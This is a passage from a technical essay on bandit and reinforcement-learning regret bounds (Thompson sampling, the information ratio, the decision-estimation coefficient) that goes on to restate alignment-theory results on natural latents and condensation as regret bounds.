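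Both bounds apply whichever player commits first. The algorithm behind the upper bound ignores the prior, so it doesn't need to see nature's choice. The lower bound holds when the agent has the advantage of moving second, so it also holds when the agent moves first.

For a fixed number of states, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in H, k and N, up to logarithms. Their dependence on the risk level differs by a factor of √ln(1/(1 − α)), and the lower bound doesn't grow with the number of states. The constants differ much more. With three states, ten actions, ten steps and α = 0.95, the upper bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about nine billion episodes. At ten billion episodes, the upper bound is about 94 billion out of a possible 100 billion, while the lower bound is about 740,000.

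## How does information gain become a regret bound?

A bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior gives a worst-case bound through the minimax theorem. One way to prove such a bound without examining each prior separately is to compare what an agent loses in each round with what it learns about which action is best. If the agent can lose a lot only when it also learns a lot, its total loss is limited because the amount it can learn is limited.

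### Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem with k slot machines, or arms, the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls, so it has to divide its pulls between the arm that looks best and arms that might be better.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm that is best in that environment. The agent therefore pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

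For example, suppose arm 1 has won 6 times out of 10 and arm 2 once out of 2, and the agent started with a uniform prior over each arm's chance of winning. The probability that arm 2 is better is 5/13, so the agent pulls arm 2 about 38 per cent of the time. If the records were 60 out of 100 and 10 out of 20, the winning rates would be the same but the agent would be surer of them, so it would pull arm 2 only about 20 per cent of the time.

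Researchers mostly ignored the method until around 2010, when experiments showed that it could beat the leading alternatives. Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it.

### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bounded the method's Bayesian regret by tracking how much the agent knows about the best arm, A*. They measure its uncertainty by the entropy

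H(A*) = −Σ P(A* = a) ln P(A* = a), summing over the arms a.

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain which arm is best and ln k when all k arms are equally likely to be. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in this entropy after the agent sees a payoff, which is the mutual information between A* and what the agent observes. The *information ratio* for round t is

Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (information gained about A* in round t).

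Suppose one of two arms wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, with even odds on which is which. Thompson sampling picks the wrong arm half the time, so its expected regret is 0.25. One payoff reduces the entropy of the agent's belief about which arm is best from 0.69 to 0.56 on average, a gain of 0.13. The information ratio is the squared regret divided by this gain, 0.0625/0.13, or about 0.48. The agent could gain 0.13 only about five times before it knew which arm was best.

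To get a regret bound, suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, and write gₜ for the information gained in round t. By the definition of the ratio, expected regret in round t is at most √(Γgₜ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of these roots over n rounds:

√g₁ + … + √gₙ ≤ √(n(g₁ + … + gₙ)).

The gains on the right add up to the total expected fall in the entropy of A*. That total can't exceed H(A*), because entropy can't go below zero. Putting these together,

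Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ H(A*) n).

This argument works for any algorithm whose information ratio has an upper limit. For Thompson sampling with payoffs between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most k/2. Because the agent pulls each arm with the probability that it is best, its expected regret is

Σ P(A* = a) × (expected payoff of a if a is best − expected payoff of a).

Regret is therefore large only if learning that an arm is best would greatly change the agent's forecast of that arm's payoff. In that case, the arm's payoff is also good evidence about whether it is best. Pinsker's inequality quantifies this link. If the averages of two forecasts differ by x, their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at least 2x². This gives the factor of ½, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the k terms in the regret gives the factor of k.

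Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is therefore at most √(½ k H(A*) n), which is never more than √(½ k n ln k). For 1,000 arms and a million rounds, the second bound is about 58,800. If the prior gives one arm a 90 per cent chance of being best and divides the rest equally, H(A*) falls from its maximum of 6.9 to about 1.0, and the first bound falls to about 22,500. Russo and Van Roy believed their bounds were the first for any algorithm to depend on how uncertain the agent is about the best action.

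The ratio is smaller when the payoff from one action gives the agent information about others. If payoffs are a linear function of d known features of each action, the ratio is at most d/2, however many actions there are. With a million actions and ten features, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 8,300, while the general bound exceeds the largest possible regret. If the agent sees every action's payoff each round, the ratio is at most ½, with no factor of k.

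Thompson sampling can also have an infinite information ratio. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent never sees these rewards. A third action gives 0 and reveals which of the other two is better. The agent should take the third action once, but Thompson sampling never takes an action that it knows isn't the best. It keeps guessing between the first two, so it loses half a point per round on average and gains no information.

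Lattimore and Szepesvári note that Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to n in problems where the agent doesn't see its losses directly. For some of these problems, they designed Mario sampling, which shifts probability towards actions that have lower expected loss and also help compare the candidates. When an agent must take clearly inferior actions to learn anything, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like n^(2/3) instead of √n.

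### A worst-case bound of √(2kn)

Lattimore and Szepesvári also showed that entropy is not the only measure of uncertainty that works in this argument. The proof needs a function F of the agent's beliefs about the best arm that rises on average as evidence arrives and has a limited range. For entropy, F is −H. Lattimore and Szepesvári instead used

F(p) = −2 Σ √pₐ, where pₐ is the probability that arm a is best.

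This function rises from −2√k when all arms are equally likely to −2 when the agent is certain, so the total gain is less than 2√k. They prove that Thompson sampling's squared expected regret in a round is at most √k times that round's expected gain in this function. The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives the bound √(√k × 2√k × n) = √(2kn).

| Measure of uncertainty | Most the agent can gain | Limit on the ratio | Product | Regret bound |
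|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6.9 | 500 | 3,454 | 58,800 |
| Square roots | 63.2 | 31.6 | 2,000 | 44,700 |

The table again uses 1,000 arms and a million rounds. The square-root version removes the factor of ln k but has a larger constant, so it gives the smaller bound only when ln k is above 4, that is, with 55 arms or more. With 10 arms and the same number of rounds, the entropy version gives about 3,400 and the square-root version about 4,500.

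The √(2kn) bound holds for every prior, including priors over arbitrary sequences of payoffs. The minimax theorem then implies that some policy has worst-case regret of at most √(2kn), even if an adversary fixes every payoff in advance. The previous best bound was √(8kn), twice as large.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The information ratio depends on the agent's beliefs, and therefore on its prior. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) replaced those beliefs with a single estimate of the environment. Their framework covers bandits and episodic learning, where each round is a complete episode and the agent's decision is the policy it follows. The environment is the same in every round.

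Let μ̂ be the agent's estimate. If it takes decision a and the true environment is μ, it has some regret r(a, μ), and it also gets evidence about whether μ̂ is wrong. Foster and colleagues measure this evidence by d(a, μ), the squared Hellinger distance between what μ and μ̂ predict the agent will observe. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. The *decision-estimation coefficient* at μ̂ is

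dec_γ(μ̂) = min over p, max over μ, of the average of r(a, μ) − γ d(a, μ).

Here the agent draws its decision a from a probability distribution p, and γ sets how much regret it will accept for a given amount of evidence. If the coefficient is low, the agent can choose p so that, whatever the true environment, any large regret comes with evidence that its estimate is wrong.

For example, suppose the agent in the repeated A/B/S problem estimates that it is in environment 1. If it plays A and is right, it has no regret. If it is wrong, it has a regret of 1 but sees a payoff of 0 where it expected 1, so the distance is 2. With γ = ½, the evidence offsets the regret and the coefficient is zero. If the agent always played S, it would have a regret of 0.4 and no evidence to offset it.

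Foster and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called *Estimation-to-Decisions*. Each round, the agent estimates the environment from its data so far, computes the distribution p that achieves the minimum in the definition, and draws a decision from it. Expected regret in a round is then at most dec_γ plus γ times the expected distance between the truth and the estimate, so

total regret ≤ n × dec_γ + γ × total estimation error,

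where dec_γ is now the largest value of the coefficient over the estimates the agent might make. This holds in every environment of the class, provided the class contains the true one. (A later section covers a robust version for when it doesn't.)

The estimate can come from the Bayesian forecaster described earlier, whose total excess logarithmic loss is at most ln(1/w) if the truth has prior weight w. On average, the total estimation error is no larger than this excess loss, so it is at most ln N when N environments have equal weights.

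For a bandit with k arms, the coefficient is at most k/γ. With 10 arms, 1,000 equally weighted environments and a million rounds, the best choice of γ is about 1,200, and the regret is at most about 16,600 in each environment. At the same γ, an environment with a prior weight of one in a million has a bound of about 24,900, whereas dividing Bayesian regret by that weight would multiply it by a million. The low weight raises the bound so little because the prior affects only the forecasts, and the agent chooses its decisions to guard against every environment in the class.

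Foster and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm and any γ, some environment in the class makes the regret at least roughly the smaller of n × dec_γ and γ. This lower bound ignores logarithmic factors and uses a version of the coefficient restricted to environments close to the estimate. For k arms, setting γ to √(kn) gives the known minimum rate, √(kn). The upper and lower bounds don't always match, mainly because only the upper bound includes the estimation error.

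One example shows why the distance has to compare whole predictions, not just average payoffs. Suppose the best arm's payoffs are only slightly better than the others', but their distant decimal places encode that arm's number. Pulling each arm about once is then enough to find the best arm, and regret never has to grow beyond about k. An agent that used only the averages would need many pulls.

### When an adversary picks the prior

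The coefficient also has a dual form, in which an adversary commits to a prior β over environments before the agent chooses its distribution p:

max over β, min over p, of the average of r(a, μ) − γ d(a, μ), with μ drawn from β.

Foster and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal when there are finitely many decisions and rewards are bounded. Bounding the original coefficient then only requires finding a good response to each prior. For a bandit, choosing each arm with the probability that it is best under β, as Thompson sampling does, gives a bound proportional to k/γ.

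The information ratio leads to a similar bound. If the ratio is at most Γ, an agent that gains information g has an expected regret of at most √(Γg). Subtracting a charge of γg leaves at most

√(Γg) − γg ≤ Γ/(4γ),

since the left side is largest when √g = √Γ/(2γ). A ratio of k/2 therefore gives k/(8γ). The information here is about the best arm, while the coefficient measures how far observations depart from an estimate, so the two quantities aren't identical. Foster and colleagues nevertheless interpret many earlier Bayesian regret proofs, including Russo and Van Roy's, as implicit bounds on the dual coefficient.

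### Inventing a belief each round

The equality between worst-case regret and the hardest Bayesian problem doesn't usually tell an agent how to act. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, Xu and Zeevi (2023) derive an explicit algorithm from the same ideas. Their agent has no prior about its environment. Each round, it solves an optimisation problem to compute a new belief, which they call an *algorithmic belief*, then acts and updates that belief using Bayes' rule.

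The agent carries only one thing from round to round, a distribution q over which action is best. It starts with q uniform. Given the distribution p from which it will draw its action, it looks for the belief ν about the environment and the best action that maximises

expected regret − (1/η) × information gained about the best action − (1/η) × KL(ν*, q).

Here ν* is the distribution over the best action that ν implies, KL is relative entropy, and η is a learning rate. Under the maximising belief, the agent would lose a lot and learn little, but ν* is still not too far from q. The agent then acts, observes the result and updates ν. Its posterior about the best action becomes the new q, and it discards the rest of ν.

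Xu and Zeevi propose two ways to choose p. *Adaptive Posterior Sampling* sets p equal to q, as Thompson sampling would. *Adaptive Minimax Sampling* picks the p that minimizes the maximum.

Xu and Zeevi prove that worst-case regret is at most (ln k)/η plus the expected sum of the sₜ, where sₜ is the maximum in round t. The proof follows ln q(a) for any fixed arm a. Because the agent uses the maximising belief, no environment can make its expected regret against a in round t exceed sₜ plus 1/η times the expected rise in ln q(a). Since ln q(a) starts at −ln k and can never exceed 0, those expected rises add up to at most ln k over the whole game.

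This step depends on a version of the minimax theorem that identifies the solution as well as its value. In the earlier problem with only actions A and B, the fair coin isn't the only best response to the hardest prior. Adding a small penalty for departing from even chances makes it the only one. Xu and Zeevi prove that in general, if such a penalty makes the best response to every prior unique, the best response to the hardest prior is a minimax solution. In their algorithm, the relative entropy terms act as the penalty, and the unique best response is the Bayesian update.

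The maximum sₜ is at most ηΓ/4, where Γ is an upper bound on the information ratio. With the best η, Adaptive Minimax Sampling has a worst-case regret of at most √(Γ n ln k). This is Russo and Van Roy's bound with ln k in place of H(A*), but it holds without a prior and even if the environment changes every round. An agent whose prior correctly favours one arm loses the benefit of that knowledge, and in the earlier example its bound rises from 22,500 back to 58,800.

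### A bandit algorithm and its tests

For bandits with win-or-lose payoffs, Xu and Zeevi found a version of Adaptive Posterior Sampling that needs no numerical optimisation. If the agent pulled an arm that had probability p, the arm's new probability is

(1 − e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η/p)) after a win, and (1 − e^η) / (1 − e^(η/p)) after a loss.

The other arms share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. With η = 0.1, an arm's 10 per cent probability rises to 15 per cent after a win or falls to 6 per cent after a loss.

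The original form of EXP3, the standard algorithm for bandits with adversarial payoffs, raises the arm's probability from 10 per cent to 23 per cent after a win and leaves it unchanged after a loss. If the probability starts at 1 per cent, a single win raises it to 99.6 per cent under EXP3, unless the size of the update is limited, but only to 9.5 per cent under the new rule. A loss has a larger effect under the new rule, which cuts the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.0005 per cent. Xu and Zeevi added a small amount of forced exploration in their experiments.

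They compared the algorithms in four simulated environments, averaging regret over 100 runs:

| Environment | Result for the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| 16 arms with fixed chances of winning | About as good as Thompson sampling, better than UCB1 |
| 16 arms with payoffs taken from horizontal lines of a Jackson Pollock painting | Better than EXP3 |
| 16 arms whose chances change after rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 | Several times less regret than EXP3 |
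| 4 arms whose chances follow sine curves | Lowest regret of the algorithms tested |

UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest plausible average payoff. In the third environment, the new algorithm did about as well as a version of Thompson sampling that restarted at each change, even though only the Thompson version was given the times of the changes. In the fourth, ordinary Thompson sampling was slow to switch arms because it had accumulated evidence as if the chances were fixed.

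These results are encouraging, but the problems were small. The best learning rate differed between environments, and Xu and Zeevi chose the range of rates after some initial tuning. The theorem also doesn't explain the success in the third environment, because it only bounds regret against the best single arm over the whole run, and there they compared the agent with the best arm in each of the four periods.

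### The concentration game

The regret bounds so far are inequalities. Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, gives an exact equation connecting Bayesian updating, regret and information. The setting is a game in which a learner chooses a probability distribution over k actions each round and nature then assigns each action a loss. The learner updates by

new weight of a ∝ old weight of a × e^(−η × loss of a),

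which is Bayes' rule if one treats e^(−η × loss) as the likelihood of the data under a. For a fixed η, the learner's regret against always taking action a is

η(Q₁ + … + Qₙ) + (1/η) ln(final weight of a / starting weight of a).

The quantity Qₜ measures how much the actions' losses differed in round t. It is (1/η²) ln E[e^(ηz)], where z is the learner's average loss minus the loss of an action drawn according to the learner's weights. For small η, it is about half the variance of the losses under those weights.

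In a one-round example with two actions, equal weights and η = 1, action 1 has a loss of 0 and action 2 has a loss of 1. The learner's expected loss is 0.5, so its regret against action 1 is 0.5. The first term of the equation is 0.12. The weight of action 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so the second term is ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38, and the two terms add up to the regret of 0.5.

Replacing each Qₜ with its largest possible value (1/8 for losses between 0 and 1) and the final weight with 1 gives the standard regret bound. In the example this gives 0.82 instead of 0.5, and nearly all the excess comes from assuming that the learner ends up certain of action 1. Over n rounds with the best η, the bound is √(½ n ln k), or about 1,860 for 1,000 actions and a million rounds. Russo and Van Roy's argument gives the same bound when the agent sees every arm's payoff and starts with no idea which arm is best.

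The equation extends the earlier result for logarithmic loss, where a Bayesian's excess loss equals the logarithm of the factor by which the weight on the true hypothesis has grown. For other losses, the excess loss also includes the Q terms. Balsubramani's general version allows comparison with a fixed mixture of actions and lets η change between rounds. Changing η adds a third term, which is never positive if η only decreases.

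The game also gives a reason to use Bayes' rule. With Bayesian weights, the learner's penalty in each round depends only on the size of nature's move, as measured by Q, and not on which actions the move favours. These weights aren't always minimax, since in some one-round games another choice has a lower worst case. But if the Q terms can add up to at most V, and the learner competes only with mixtures whose relative entropy from its prior is at most C, then with the best fixed η its regret is at most 2√(CV) for any number of rounds.

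Balsubramani says the contribution is a matter of accounting and the rates are not new. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only one loss per round, so it has to apply the update to estimates of the others. The equation still holds for the estimated losses, but getting the best bandit rate from it requires a separate bound on their Q terms.

### Which results come with an algorithm?

Lattimore and Szepesvári's √(2kn) is the lowest worst-case regret bound here for k = 1,000 arms and n = 1,000,000 rounds, but their proof does not construct the policy that achieves it. The earlier √(8kn) bound, by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, holds for an explicit algorithm, online mirror descent.

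| Result | Regret bound | What the bound covers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Van Roy | 58,800 | Average under the agent's prior | Thompson sampling |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | 44,700 | Worst case | None given |
| Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi | 89,400 | Worst case | Online mirror descent |
| Xu and Zeevi, minimax version | 58,800 | Worst case | Requires an optimisation each round |
| Xu and Zeevi, bandit formula | 235,000 | Worst case | Two short formulas |

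The bandit formula has the weakest guarantee in the table, although it did well in the experiments.

Estimation-to-Decisions is also an explicit algorithm, but it is practical only if the agent can solve the optimisation problem in the coefficient's definition. It can waste effort estimating parts of the environment that don't affect the choice. For k arms with unrestricted payoffs, the estimation error grows roughly in proportion to k, so the regret bound is around k√n. With 1,000 arms and a million rounds, the bound is around a million, which is the most the agent could lose.

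Foster and colleagues prove a better bound, of order √(kn ln k), in which the only uncertainty that counts is the agent's uncertainty about which arm is best. The proof uses the hardest prior and gives no algorithm. Later work by Foster and others gave an algorithm with the same guarantee, but Xu and Zeevi point out that it has to search a space of functions, which is usually intractable.

Xu and Zeevi's own method searches over actions and environments instead, which is easier but not always fast. For bandits whose payoff is an unknown concave function of d variables, they give the first algorithm that achieves the best known regret rate, about d^2.5 √n, in finite running time, though that time grows exponentially with d.

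## Can information-theoretic results in alignment theory be restated as regret bounds?

Alignment theorists who study how agents form concepts usually state their results in bits, under a single probability distribution, without rewards or actions. These results often translate exactly into statements about regret for an agent that only makes forecasts, but they need further assumptions for an agent that acts, and theorems about shared concepts leave out some of what a regret bound requires.

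### Excess code length

A code assigns a string of binary digits to each message, and a good code gives shorter strings to more likely messages. If the designer assigns probability q(x) to message x, the ideal string for x has log₂(1/q(x)) digits, so a message with probability 1/8 gets three digits. If the messages actually come from a distribution p, the code still uses log₂(1/q(x)) digits for message x, while a code built for p would use log₂(1/p(x)).

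Coding theorists call this difference in code length redundancy. It is also the excess logarithmic loss of a forecaster who believes q, compared with one who knows p. (The earlier figures for logarithmic loss were in nats, and a bit is about 0.69 nats.) *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) defines average regret as the expected value of this difference, which equals the relative entropy D(p‖q). A theorem about excess code length is therefore also a theorem about regret, with the code as the policy and the source of the messages as the environment.

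### The redundancy-capacity theorem

Write p_θ for the distribution that hypothesis θ gives to the data X, and W for a prior over hypotheses. The Bayesian regret of a forecaster q is

I_W(θ; X) + D(m_W‖q),

where m_W is the average of the hypotheses weighted by W, and I_W is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the data. The second term is zero only if q is m_W. The lowest possible Bayesian regret is therefore the mutual information, the amount that the forecaster expects the data to reveal about the hypothesis. *Redundancy-capacity* is the name of the corresponding theorem for the worst case:

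min over q, max over θ, of D(p_θ‖q) = max over W of I_W(θ; X).

The right side is the capacity of a communication channel in which someone sends a hypothesis θ and the receiver sees only the data X that θ generates. Capacity is the most information that X can carry about θ, over all ways of choosing θ. By the theorem, the hypotheses that are hardest to predict as a group are those that the data can best distinguish. If all the hypotheses made the same predictions, the forecaster would have no regret because there would be nothing to learn.

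*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko. It proves the result for a finite set of possible data, using Sion's theorem, which also gives the equality between minimax regret and the hardest Bayesian problem. The proof needs an extra step because logarithmic loss is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that happens.

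For example, suppose a coin either always lands heads or is fair, and the forecaster has to predict one toss.

| Probability given to heads | Regret if the coin always lands heads (bits) | Regret if the coin is fair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The minimax forecast is 0.8, which is also the Bayesian forecast for a prior that gives the always-heads coin a probability of 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under that prior, the toss carries 0.32 bits of information about which coin was tossed, the maximum for any prior. With even odds, the forecast is 0.75 and the toss carries 0.31 bits.

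In the A/B/S example, knowing the hardest prior wasn't enough to find the minimax policy, because several policies could tie as Bayes-optimal. Logarithmic loss has no such ties, since only m_W makes the second term zero. Bondaschi and Gastpar note that if a prior achieves the capacity, its mixture is minimax. They add that a formula for this prior is rarely available, but standard algorithms can often approximate it.

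Capacity usually grows slowly with the amount of data. For a smooth family with k parameters, *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) gives the regret per observation as about k log(N)/(2N) after N observations, which matches Hutter's rate for smooth classes. For a family with 1,000 parameters, the total regret over a million observations is about 10,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per observation.

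Merhav and Feder proved a stronger version of the theorem. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) interprets it as showing that the minimax code is close to the best possible for most other sources as well as the worst one. The earlier example of an agent that wastes reward in an easy environment showed that minimax policies for decision problems do not have this property in general.

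Bondaschi and Gastpar extend the theorem to a forecaster that receives a batch of training sequences before predicting a new one. This is an idealised version of how developers train language models. The minimax regret on the new sequence is then the largest possible mutual information between the hypothesis and that sequence, given the training batch.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents with different internal models can translate each other's concepts. They treat a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide the observations into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions on a latent Λ:

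- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Many rolls of a loaded die are independent once one knows the bias, so the bias mediates between them.
- *Redundancy*: each part is enough to determine Λ by itself. One can read the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of it.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because it can be measured from any fairly large chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are unrelated once the temperature is known.

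Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model with a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is information that they share. Bob's latent must contain everything they share, so it determines Alice's. The converse holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, as both satisfy mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each.

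The theorem also tolerates errors. Let ε_med be the mediation error in bits, which is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once one knows Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the redundancy error, the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing either part. Then

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Under a uniform prior over the bias, someone who sees the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

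This conclusion is a bound on regret under logarithmic loss. A forecaster who predicts Alice's latent from Bob's loses, on average, at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits more than an oracle who already knows Alice's. The probability that one's best guess about a quantity is wrong is at most half one's remaining uncertainty about it in bits, so someone who knows the bias and earns a reward of 1 for correctly naming the median has an expected regret of at most 0.06.

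That regret is an average under Carol's prior. If the coin is exactly fair, knowing the bias doesn't help, and the regret is about 0.5. The uniform prior gives an exactly fair coin a probability of zero, so this case adds nothing to the average. The theorem is a Bayesian bound and, like any other, it doesn't guarantee low regret in environments to which the prior gives little or no weight.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may have reached this agreement by learning, but the theorem doesn't cover how or how long it took. Regret bounds can partly explain how they come to agree. If both use Bayes' rule on the same data, and each gives the true distribution positive weight, the ln(1/weight) bound limits each one's total excess loss, so both their forecasts approach the truth.

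A gap remains even then, because learners agree only approximately after a finite time, while Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but assume exact agreement. One of their lemmas could help close this gap. If a distribution satisfies a condition such as mediation exactly, any distribution within ε bits of it satisfies the same condition to within ε bits.

### Condensation

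Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with whole systems of concepts. In *Condensation*, a 2025 post explaining the theory, Abram Demski compares the problem to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep notebooks, tag each one with the questions it helps to answer, and fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. They try to fetch as little text as possible, and it doesn't matter how much they store.

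In the formal version, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latents tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it. For a given set of questions, the *conditioned score* adds up the entropy of each latent the clerks fetch, conditional on the latents that have all of its tags and at least one more. This total can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and a *perfect condensation* reaches that minimum for every set of questions.

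Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as *cat* or *dog*. The topic takes one bit, and each word choice takes one more. The table compares three ways of storing this information.

| Question | Fewest bits possible | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
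|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The excess over the second column is a regret, measured against someone who knew the questions in advance and stored only what it took to answer them. Questions play the role of environments in a regret bound, and a perfect condensation has zero regret on every question. Demski remarks that the probabilities of the questions don't matter in that case. The same is true of mazes for the mouse that can see its maze, since a policy with zero regret in every environment is best under every prior.

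Perfect condensations don't always exist, even approximately. Take two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair shares information that could be stored just once. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits to answer all the questions together, where 2 would do, and any other arrangement takes extra bits to answer at least one question on its own. Choosing an arrangement therefore means trading one question off against another, which again requires a choice between averaging and the worst case.

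The correspondence theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of questions, each condensation has a bundle containing the latent tagged with exactly that set and all the latents above it. The theorem states that the two bundles are functions of each other. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain that Eisenstat's approximate version bounds the remaining uncertainty in bits. The bound allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents and adds a penalty for latents that depend on each other in ways a perfect condensation rules out.

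Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement result for natural latents is a special case. A natural latent gives a condensation that has one shared latent and private remainders, and the error at most doubles. Condensation covers many more structures, but its guarantee for individual pieces is weaker, because a single latent in one system may correspond to a bundle of latents in the other.

It is still unclear how often the theorem applies. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) asks for less artificial examples that meet its conditions well. He also describes models of a random walk that divide time at different points. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few latents from one model nearly determine each latent in the other.

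Kirchner computed the score for features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features, got 86 per cent of the way to the score of the true concepts. They did worse than principal component analysis, a much older method, when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. Kirchner did not test the theorem's claim that two good condensations agree.

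### From a prior weight to a decision

Standard inequalities can turn a result stated in bits into a bound on decision losses when an agent's actions don't affect what it observes. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and its utility for the day lies between 0 and 1. It forecasts the weather with a Bayesian mixture in which the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

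The agent's total expected excess loss is at most ln(2¹⁰⁰), or 69.3 nats, however long it runs. This total is the sum of the expected relative entropies between the true distribution of each day's weather and the agent's forecast. After about 3,470 days, the average is at most 69.3/3,470, or 0.02 nats per day.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the relative entropy is 0.02, the agent's estimate of an action's expected utility is off by at most √(0.02/2), or 0.1. The average error over the run is also at most 0.1, because the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average. The agent may overrate the action it picks by 0.1 and underrate the best action by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 per day on average compared with someone who knows the true hypothesis.

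For a run of T days and a true hypothesis of weight w, the same steps give

total regret ≤ √(2T ln(1/w)).

This is a per-environment guarantee, and w enters only through its logarithm.

| Prior weight of the truth | Total excess loss (nats) | Days until average regret is at most 0.2 | Days until it is at most 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2¹⁰ | 6.9 | 350 | 35,000 |
| 1/2¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 3,470 | 347,000 |
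| 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 34,700 | 3,470,000 |

These figures can be pessimistic. If someone who knew the true hypothesis would lose nothing, Hutter's 2003 bound limits the agent's total loss to 2 ln(1/w), or about 139, however long the run. The calculation above allows a total loss of 693 by day 3,470.

### Actions never tried, and a truth left out

The umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the agent can use one forecast to judge both options. If observations depend on actions, the 69.3 nats cover only forecasts for the actions the agent takes. Its forecasts for other actions can stay wrong forever, as they do for the agent that never lifts its arm.

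Forced exploration can fix this where mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions, each affecting only that day's reward, and takes each action with a probability of at least 1 per cent every day. Any error in the forecast for one action then adds at least a hundredth of its size to the total. The agent needs up to a hundred times as long, about 347,000 days, to guarantee an average error of 0.1 for each action. Meanwhile, exploring on a tenth of the days could reduce its average reward by up to another 0.1 a day. Algorithms based on the decision-estimation coefficient address this problem more efficiently.

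The calculation also fails if the true hypothesis is not in the mixture, because its weight is then zero. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study this case and measure a forecaster's regret against the best hypothesis in the class. They find that, under certain regularity conditions, the minimax regret is about the same as if the data had come from the class. They conclude that the difficulty of learning depends mainly on the hypotheses the learner is compared with, rather than on the wider set of processes that might have produced the data.

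Low regret doesn't make the forecasts accurate. The Bayesian in the earlier market simulation settled on a probability of 0.8 when the truth was 0.7. It has almost no regret relative to its class, but it loses 0.028 nats per round compared with the truth. This excess loss passes 69.3 nats after about 2,500 rounds, and the Bayesian's estimates of expected utility can stay wrong by 0.1 indefinitely.

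### Sharing a concept without knowing what to do

Theorems about shared concepts are also limited because they don't involve reward. In Kirchner's example, the topic is an exact natural latent for the three words, so two agents who both use it can translate it without error. Suppose an agent that knows only the topic gets a reward of 1 for naming the second word correctly. It has to guess between two equally likely words, so its regret is 0.5. Another agent could store all three words and have no regret, even without a separate concept of a topic.

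A result about natural latents gives a regret bound if the reward depends only on the agent's action and Alice's latent. An agent that knows Bob's latent can then guess Alice's and act on the guess. With rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most half the translation error in bits, by the argument used for the median. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't require rewards to take this form, and some don't. A chemist may care about the temperature of a gas, but someone trying to avoid one radioactive atom in it cares about where that atom is.

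### Mixing different universes

The umbrella calculation also assumes that utility depends on what the agent observes, but people often care about things they can't observe. A simple remedy is to replace the utility of the world with its expected value given the agent's observations and actions, which makes utility a function of the history. Kosoy objects that this mixes different universes.

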